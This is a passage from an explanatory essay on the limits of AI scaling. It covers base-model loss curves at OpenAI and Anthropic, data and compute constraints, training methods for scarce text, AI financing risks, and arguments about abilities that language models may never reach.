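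Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best models across the industry gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more compute for each answer, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration in four separate measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these.

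Loss and ability were no more closely related after loss began to fall. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. They gained 27 points in the next 19 months, a slower rate, even though the whole fall in loss from 0.902 to 0.761 happened in that period. This comparison is rough, because a point near the top of the scale may represent more than a point lower down, and because Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public settings. According to 机器之心, METR also observed that the index did not accelerate nearly as much as loss did.

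Reinforcement learning may have already produced its easiest gains, as McGrew expected, with better base models then keeping overall progress going. Another possibility is that lower loss on company code does not bring a proportionate gain in other abilities. Pachocki believes better prediction eventually produces new abilities that nobody can forecast, and OpenAI's models did develop striking new skills in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. But OpenAI also kept improving its post-training over the same period, so the timing alone does not show how much better base models contributed to those skills.

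### Could the fall be an artifact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the limits of scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it but considers it possible.

One potential cause is a change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer ones. Each token is then harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If, for example, the new tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.81 in GPT-4's units, and the apparent standstill between the two models would be a large improvement.

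It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this change. If it did not, the flat stretch may be partly an artifact, but the switch happened in 2024 and cannot explain a fall that began in 2026. A tokenizer change in 2026 could account for the whole fall from 0.902 to 0.761 only if it split the same code into about 19% more tokens, and a larger set of tokens normally produces fewer.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. This matters less for comparing models than for measuring the absolute level of loss, because the same unusually easy or difficult file affects every model. A more serious concern is that the text consists only of code. Programming became one of the main commercial uses of language models in these years, and a developer who adds more or better code to the training data will lower loss on code without necessarily improving predictions of legal documents or novels.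 If the snapshot is recent, later models also benefit from having trained on newer programming tools and conventions. Both effects would exaggerate the general improvement in base models.

Training choices can also affect loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a poor basis for safety limits. 机器之心 lists several of his examples of how developers could raise loss without making the finished model worse, such as changing how quickly the adjustments to the model shrink near the end of pretraining, or adding a second training goal besides predicting the next token. If he is right, some of OpenAI's earlier models may have had a higher loss than their ability warranted. No evidence has emerged that this happened, but the possibility means that a small difference in loss between two models need not reflect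 a difference in ability.

However, OpenAI was already using this measure well before the fall, so it did not adopt it to produce an impressive chart. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking experiments, summarized a discussion by the GPT-4.5 team in 2025. According to the summary, the team judged models by their loss on internal code because it considered public tests unreliable. Models train on so much of the internet that their training data often includes the test questions or close variants.

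The best check on OpenAI's curve is a curve from another company. None was available when Pachocki published his figures, but Kaplan released Anthropic's 12 days later. Microsoft's head of AI had already objected that such scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Kaplan agrees that the heights of the two curves can't be compared directly but maintains that their shapes can, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

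The loss of Anthropic's base models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and stayed there until at least February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 by April 2026, and the strongest internal model had a loss of 0.225 that November. Loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and by 0.043 a year afterwards, about twice as fast. Anthropic's base models therefore also stalled and then improved, so a quirk of OpenAI's code or tokenizer is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

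Anthropic's acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's and depends on unreleased models. Among the models Anthropic had released, loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.237 between April and the autumn, or roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year. There is good evidence that base models started improving again, but the sevenfold acceleration was measured only for OpenAI, on one small collection of code, over less than a year.

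### How much compute is the fall worth?

We can judge the size of the improvement by estimating how much extra compute would have produced it if OpenAI had changed nothing else. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 100 times the compute halves the reducible part of the loss, which is the part above the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects models to gain further abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, according to the Free Press Journal, so he presumably thinks the floor is lower. The table applies the halving rule to four possible floors.

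| Assumed floor | Extra compute equivalent to the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Extra compute equivalent to the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4 times | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 1.6 times | 18 times |
| 0.60 | 1.9 times | 65 times |
| 0.65 | 2.2 times | 230 times |

The same fall in loss could correspond to a 6-fold or a 230-fold increase in compute, depending on a number that nobody has measured. The rule also comes from models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained mostly on general text, and loss on code may fall faster or more slowly. These figures are therefore only a rough guide.

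The GPT-4.5 column is less sensitive to the floor, and it lends some support to the 2024 reports. At any of these floors, GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to roughly one and a half to two times the compute. If OpenAI used many times more compute, as GPT-4.5's reputation as a very large model suggests, the extra compute helped less than the formula predicts. The people who were disappointed with Orion may have seen a real shortfall. Later models went well beyond GPT-4.5, so the shortfall might have been peculiar to that training run or to the methods OpenAI was using at the time.

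### What made base models improve again

In a footnote to Pachocki's post, described by the Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. This is the most direct testimony available, from people who know what went into each model. However, it groups research with compute, and the disagreement about limits is largely over how to separate the two.

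More compute is an obvious possible explanation. If a shortage of chips held back pretraining in 2025, as You argued, new data centers would have let OpenAI train larger models in 2026, and loss would have fallen much as existing scaling laws predict. The loss series cannot confirm this because it does not include each model's training compute.

Anthropic's figures suggest that training methods improved. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. These include models that were the most capable available when they came out. GPT-5 would have needed more than ten times that amount for pretraining alone if OpenAI had kept increasing compute as it had for earlier models. Kaplan concludes that models have become more capable mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning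 methods that reach the same performance with less compute. He thinks a developer might stay among the leaders without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

Anthropic has some interest in this argument because it has campaigned since June 2026 to lower the legal threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 operations to 10^25. But the disclosure is specific and surprising, and it is strong evidence that Anthropic's improvement did not require enormous training runs. It does not show that compute in general was unimportant. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Finding a method that reduces the compute needed for the final run may have taken thousands of compute-intensive experiments.

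AI systems may have found or tested some of these improvements. METR spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of this acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate depends partly on internal models. Based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace didn't change apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

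A late-2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers another explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed the first speedup to AI systems doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, and most people attributed it to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic may simply have sped up for the same reason a year later. If each company had one such speedup at a different time, the industry as a whole would not be accelerating repeatedly.

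Kaplan's loss figures count partly against this explanation. Anthropic's base-model loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, and reinforcement learning after pretraining cannot have caused that. Anthropic evidently had better base models, and perhaps also more reinforcement learning. Nostalgebraist's argument still weakens the case for automation, because a one-time change in training can bend a chart in the same way as a general speed-up in research.

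The timing at OpenAI also suggests that automation was not the main cause, at least at first. Researchers must choose a design before pretraining begins, so the models that started the fall in February 2026 mostly reflect decisions from 2025. For much of that year, the best agents could handle programming tasks of at most a few hours. They could have helped researchers write code and run experiments, but it is hard to see how they could have produced most of a large improvement in pretraining. AI could have contributed much more to the models from the second half of 2026, and OpenAI's remark about design input concerns its latest models.

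The recovery shows that pretraining had not already delivered almost everything it could by 2024, as the strongest version of the "wall" claim held. The methods of 2024 may still have offered little further improvement at a price anyone was willing to pay. The plateau was partly a research limit if methods already within reach ended it, and a resource limit if new chips did. Loss would fall the same way in both cases, so the fall alone can't distinguish between them.

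Only experiments could show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods, and few outside the leading companies could afford them. A developer would have to train one model with its 2024 methods and 2026 compute, and another with its 2026 methods and 2024 compute. Suppose that the original model had a loss of 0.90, that extra compute alone lowered it to 0.86, that better methods alone lowered it to 0.84, and that the two together lowered it to 0.76. Compute alone would account for 0.04 of the improvement and methods alone for 0.06. The remaining 0.04 would appear only when the developer used both, and no calculation could assign it to either one. The experiment would also leave out the compute that researchers had used to find the better methods, because it would count only the final training run.

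## Are data, computing power or money running out?

Researchers have forecast when text will run out in more detail than they have for computing power or money. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text people have written and when a single training run would use all of it. In a 2024 revision, they put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the index holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

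Much of this text is too low in quality to help a model. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. However, training on the good part several times would help as much as having three to five times more of it. With both corrections, Epoch AI estimates the effective supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

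The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size was growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, the team expected a single training run to use all the available text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

The forecast period has now begun, but no known training run has come close to using up the supply of text. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, a hundredth of the forecast's end point. The ideal amount of text grows only with the square root of compute, so a run of that size would ideally use about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the supply projected for 2028. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, for which the ideal is at most 18 trillion tokens. These figures are rough because leading companies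 rarely publish token counts and often train a model on more text than the formula gives, to keep it small and cheap to run. The forecast assumed that runs would keep growing, so the supply will last longer if developers keep getting better models from modest runs.

The best text may run short much sooner than text in general. Bryant and Liu write, without giving measurements, that even leading developers are starting to reuse text as fresh web pages run out. The AI100 panel's warning was also about high-quality data. In specialised fields such as mathematics, a developer may already have more compute than it can use on new text.

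### Training on the same text again

Each pass a model makes through its training text is called an epoch. On a second pass, the model can get better at patterns that also hold in other text, such as grammar or the usual steps of a proof. It can also memorise particular passages and then do worse on new text, which researchers call overfitting.

In a widely used 2023 formula, each extra epoch helps less than the one before but never does harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and found that harm does occur. The simplest version of their formula adds one term to the scaling law of 2022:

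L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and N is again the number of parameters. The third term treats repeated text as if it were new. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which rises with each repeat and with the size of the model relative to its text. P measures how easily a given training procedure overfits.

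The team then used a fuller version of the formula to plan training runs. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the best plan was a model with 700 million parameters and ten epochs under the 2022 law, and one with 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under the new formula. The first model reached a perplexity of 20.4 and the second reached 17.7.

Developers can also reduce overfitting directly, usually through weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step so that only those that remain useful stay large. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, a setting often copied from GPT-3, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model did best at 3.2,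 about 30 times the usual value, and with proper tuning bigger models kept improving. Lovelace and colleagues later found that raising weight decay to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues next trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. This helps because each model tends to pick up somewhat different features of the text. Together, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached a loss that the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times extrapolates to infinitely many models of infinite size. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but the team also trained a single model with 300 million parameters partly on text generated by eight models of that size, and the single model kept 83% of the gain.

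They also continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing Meta model, on mathematical text. Averaging eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens gave 40.6% correct answers on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. Part of this gain came from ordinary tuning. Processing the text in smaller batches raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use these smaller batches.

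### Learning by filling in gaps

A diffusion language model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens in a text from the tokens on both sides. Each epoch hides a different selection, so the same sentence provides a new prediction task each time, whereas an ordinary model repeats the same task.

This seems to make diffusion models better at learning from scarce text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained one model of each kind, both with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports the same reversal on 100 million tokens.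 Ordinary models led at the compute the 2022 law recommends, and diffusion models led after many more epochs.

The advantage depends on repeating the data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a single epoch, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary ones given the same compute. It also predicts, from much smaller experiments, that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before it got worse. That would take roughly 7 × 10^25 operations, which a leading developer could afford.

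Later work suggests that much of the diffusion models' advantage came from comparing them with ordinary models trained with too little weight decay. Both comparisons had used the customary value of 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters. At the customary setting, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay the figures were 3.48 and 3.42, which is roughly a tie because the method for measuring a diffusion model's loss can overstate it. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the remaining benefit mainly to randomly hiding tokens. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on masked text alongside the clean text, the gain was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much data. Their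 direct comparison with diffusion models stopped at 664 million parameters, so it does not settle what would happen with 10 billion tokens of code.

Another way to get more from the same text is to run it through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise it. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained such looped models for ten epochs on 100 million tokens. The looped models matched the best loss of a well-tuned standard model with 2.2 times less compute.

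| Method | Parameters | Different tokens | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay and averaging (Kim and colleagues) | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion | Same loss with 3.75 times less text |
| Planning with an overfitting penalty (Lovelace and colleagues) | 15 million to 2.2 billion | 50 million to 6 billion | Perplexity of 17.7 instead of 20.4 |
| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | 1 billion to 8 billion | 0.5 billion to 96 billion | Same scores with about 3 times less text, against weak weight decay |
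| Masked text in ordinary training (Xu and colleagues) | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million | Equivalent to 1.3 times more text |

None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a leading model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, 1,500 times as many as in the Python experiment. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that their savings will persist with more text, but their five averaged models took at least 5,000 times the compute that is optimal for 200 million tokens under the 2022 law. At the same ratio, 15 trillion tokens would take more than 10^29 operations, hundreds of times the largest known run. Leading developers could use stronger weight decay now, but the full method needs far more compute per token than they have.

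If demand for text kept growing 2.4-fold a year, even a data saving that held at full scale would only delay the shortage. Needing 3.75 times less text would delay it by about 18 months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding the text on closed platforms and in private messages would delay it by about as long, but would gravely violate users' privacy.

### Text written by models

Models can also write text for other models to learn from. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so quantity is no obstacle. But a model trained on another model's output can lose rare information. Suppose one in a million generated sentences mentions a certain moth, and a developer trains the next model on a million of them. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the moth, in which case the next model cannot learn about it. Over several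 generations of models, the text becomes increasingly uniform and unrealistic, an effect called model collapse.

According to Villalobos and colleagues, mixing human text with the generated text reduces this risk, as does making the training text more varied. Kim and colleagues found that mixing can even improve performance. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the first, which is surprising because the generated text added no new facts. The likely explanation is that learning from another model works like averaging two models, which also helped in their other experiments.

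Generated text can add new information when something outside the model checks it. A program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid, and the developer can discard the failures. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. No such check exists for most essays or legal advice. When Villalobos and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, it was unclear whether generated text would work as well in those areas.

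### Chips and electricity

Nearly every way of getting more out of a limited supply of text uses more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts updated on 5 November, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if leading developers take a larger share of the chips. They have some room to do so, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the top five developers together probably used less than half.

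Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach nine months, because beyond that length a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the fivefold yearly increase would fall to about 3.6-fold.

Electricity and construction limit how many chips a developer can put in one place. The largest AI data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much in 14 months. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, and Epoch AI thinks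 current trends can continue through 2030. Chips and power are therefore more likely to slow growth than stop it.

The growth of the largest runs may already have slowed. If they had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, somebody should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. Epoch AI knew of no such model, but companies keep many runs secret. Anthropic's figures also suggest that some companies had found better uses for their chips.

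### Money

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion today, one in four years would cost $150 billion. The cost of the data centers is already straining credit markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published in December, said that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies and most of that as debt. The July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the pace of investment historically unprecedented but found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers.

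On 26 November 2026 the Bank gave a stronger warning. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, and described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". "Circular" means that AI companies finance one another, as when the chipmaker Nvidia backs the obligations of other companies in its supply chain. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that the expected bond total is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance. The Bank also thought AI borrowing might be large enough to push up real interest rates worldwide, which would make borrowing more expensive for everyone.

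Lenders are still lending, and the Bank expects AI companies to need more money in 2027. But Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that some private credit funds have become choosier about data centers. The cloud companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, and the Bank warned that these could come under strain if people expected less revenue from AI.

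Money can run out much faster than text or chips, because a lender can change its mind in a day, while a working data center will still work next month. A widespread belief that models have stopped improving could cut off funding for larger training runs, which would slow progress even if the belief were wrong.

### The price of more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs text, so it eases the shortage of data. It has its own steep costs, which follow from the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their training runs. Rearranging their formula gives the compute needed to achieve a fraction f of the total possible gain:

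C = Cmid × (f / (1 − f))^(1/k)

The table gives the compute required as a multiple of Cmid, the compute that achieves half of the gain, for two illustrative values of the steepness k.

| Share of possible gain | Compute if k = 1 | Compute if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 99 | 10 |

A higher ceiling can greatly reduce the compute needed. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers, k is 1, and the developer wants 50%. With a ceiling of 52%, reaching 50% takes 15 times Cmid in compute. If the correction that raised the ceiling to 61% left Cmid and k unchanged, it would take 2.7 times Cmid. With the 52% ceiling, no amount of compute would bring the model to 55%.

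OpenAI was able to increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, because reinforcement learning was still a small part of training. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. If that total grows fivefold a year, this increase takes slightly more than a year, and each later tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Gains that depend on these increases will come more slowly unless the methods improve.

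### Which limits have moved

The amount of text people have written, the output of chip factories and the time it takes to build a power supply are real limits, at least for the next few years, but even these depend partly on price. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They dismissed this as uneconomical, but cloud companies are now borrowing similar sums for data centers.

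New ideas have already let developers get more out of the available text several times. Researchers learned to filter web pages so well that models trained on them outperformed models trained on hand-picked sources, which greatly enlarged the usable supply. They then learned how often a model can reuse text and how to limit overfitting, using stronger weight decay and averaging several models. Stronger weight decay needed no new chips or data, and model averaging is decades old, so by the test in the first section, the old limit on learning from scarce text was a research limit. It is less clear that researchers lacked imagination, because developers had little reason to train repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens while new text was plentiful.

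Most of these ideas ease the shortage of text by using more compute, which requires more chips, power and borrowed money. Better planning of training runs is an exception, since Lovelace and colleagues got a better model from the same text and number of operations. Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the largest models can also be trained with less compute, although the company has not disclosed how much text those models needed.

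## Are there abilities that language models cannot reach at any scale?

There might be things that language models could never learn to do, even with unlimited text, chips and money. Some critics use mathematical proofs to argue for such a method limit. Others point out that models need enormous amounts of practice, stop learning when training ends, or predict words instead of events in the world. Poor performance today is not enough to establish a method limit, because models have often improved at things they once did badly.

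### Proofs that models must fail

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects several proofs that no language model can be free of hallucination, defined in the theorems as any answer that differs from the correct one. The first proof uses diagonalization, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. It assumes that a computer could list all the models it covers one by one, and that each model gives a definite answer to every input. The proof also lists all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second question, and so on.

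| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 answers | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 answers | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | yes | no |

The pattern continues however long the list is, so every model on it gets at least one question wrong.

The reasoning is sound, but the "correct" answers here are defined as the opposite of whatever the models output, so they need not have anything to do with arithmetic, history or medicine. A program that adds perfectly could be on the list and would fail only by this invented standard. Mohsin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible. Their proof also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it does not rule out a model that never states anything false.

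This theorem still applies to models that reason at length or use software tools, because a model combined with a calculator or a search program is another program on the list. But people are in a similar position. If you ask somebody, "Will you answer no to this question?" and accept only yes or no, either answer is wrong. Nobody would take this as a limit on human intelligence, and the theorem is no better evidence of a limit on models.

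A second proof concerns the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model which has to answer yes or no must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only 50, a programmer could store the 50 correct answers in a table and use the model for everything else. The table and the model together would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any finite number of mistakes.

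This result is more relevant to practice, since programmers often want to know whether a loop will end. However, it doesn't show how common the mistakes are. Even infinitely many mistakes could be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers. The result also covers only models that must answer. A model that says it is unsure about the hard cases could be right about all the others. Tools don't remove this limit, and it applies to people too unless human thought can do something no computer can.

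Undecidability does not prevent anyone from settling a particular case, even a very hard one. A programmer could write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops when it finds one. For 167 years nobody knew whether this program would stop. In November 2026, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, which means the program will never stop.

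Mohsin and colleagues also prove that a finite model cannot store unlimited amounts of unrelated information. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 16 trillion independent yes-or-no facts. Brains and libraries have finite capacity too. Tools do help with this limit, because a model that can search a database does not need to memorise its contents. Some of the other weaknesses the team lists seem easier to fix. For instance, models make poor use of very long texts, partly because their training included few texts of that length, and the team suggests changing the training schedule to correct this.

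### Learning from little practice

Sutskever bases his claim that models generalize far worse than people on everyday failures, such as one he described to Patel in 2025. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model brings back the first. Yet the same models did very well on difficult tests. Sutskever suspected that companies were designing their reinforcement learning tasks with those tests in mind.

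Sutskever compared this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first.

Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, LeCun's example of how little practice people need. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. That system is not a language model, so the need for so much practice seems to be a problem with neural networks more generally, and replacing next-word prediction might not solve it.

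One reply is that people only appear to learn quickly because evolution did most of the training. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anybody for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he argues, the brain must have a better general method of learning, not just inherited knowledge.

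The size of the human genome supports Sutskever's view. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, while the text Meta used to train Llama 3 came to about 60,000 gigabytes. Evolution cannot have passed on anything like that much knowledge, but it could have passed on a good learning method, along with brain structures for language, planning and spatial reasoning that people now reuse for mathematics. In that case the better method exists, as he believes, but evolution took a very long time to find it. Sutskever also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to copy.

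His example is less clear-cut than it sounds because it omits much of the training. A gifted student who does well after 100 hours has already had years of schooling. Such a student is also unusual, since most people need years of lessons to learn algebra and many never learn to program.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC test to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Language models did badly for five years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use far more compute. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, so the result also fits Sutskever's picture of the student who practises too much. Still, the hidden test puzzles were new, and o3 solved most of them from a few examples each.

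Poor generalization does not by itself put any ability out of reach. A model that generalizes poorly needs more practice, but with enough of it the model can become as good as one that generalizes well. Poor generalization becomes a limit where there are few examples to learn from, as with a rare disease or the unwritten habits of one company. The experiments with limited text in the previous section suggest that better training can reduce the amount of data a model needs, but only by a factor of a few.

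### Learning after training ends

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models do not learn from experience, because their parameters no longer change once people start using them. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described a method called temporal-difference learning, which, as Transformer notes, later turned out to match how the brain's dopamine system works. The learner estimates how well each situation is likely to turn out and corrects the estimate after every step. In its simplest form:

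new V(before) = V(before) + α × (reward + V(after) − V(before))

V is the estimated value of a situation, and α sets how quickly the learner revises that estimate. Suppose a chess player believes she has a 60% chance of winning, then loses a bishop and puts her chance at 30%. If α is 0.1, she lowers her estimate for the earlier position to 57% without waiting for the game to end. She will be slightly more careful the next time she is in a similar position.

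A chatbot can use a correction only while the correction remains in the text it is reading. Its parameters stay the same, so it starts the next conversation without having learned anything. Developers work around this by letting models save notes and search past conversations, and by training new versions.

Sutskever shares some of Sutton's concern. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do.

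How much fixed parameters matter depends on how well written notes can replace learning. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on their proof, which fills 175,187 files. If Claude's parameters stayed the same throughout, as they normally do in use, then written records were enough to sustain a very long piece of original work. But mathematics is unusually easy to write down, and anybody can reuse a small result exactly after it is proved. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse without being able to explain how, and notes would help a model much less in learning that skill.

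The design of neural networks doesn't require developers to freeze a model's parameters. They could keep training the model while people use it, but new training can damage what it has already learned, including from its safety training. Continual learning is therefore an unsolved problem, but it hasn't been proven impossible.

Some people expected Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), to present a solution in 2026. On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected the company to launch its first language model by early the following week. Unnamed experts speculated that the model could update its parameters while reading a document. A researcher at the University of Toronto wrote on X that he had tried a model with unlimited memory but did not name the company that made it.

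SSI had still not released the model by early December, as far as public reports show, so there are no results to judge. Singh's later overview of SSI and similar companies, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, does not mention a model. The most informative public statement is still a July press release, SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). Sutskever says there that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up", and the two companies expect new chips to increase SSI's compute tenfold. Nvidia invested after seeing some of this research in private, which is mildly encouraging, although Nvidia also supplies the chips.

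### Predicting states instead of words

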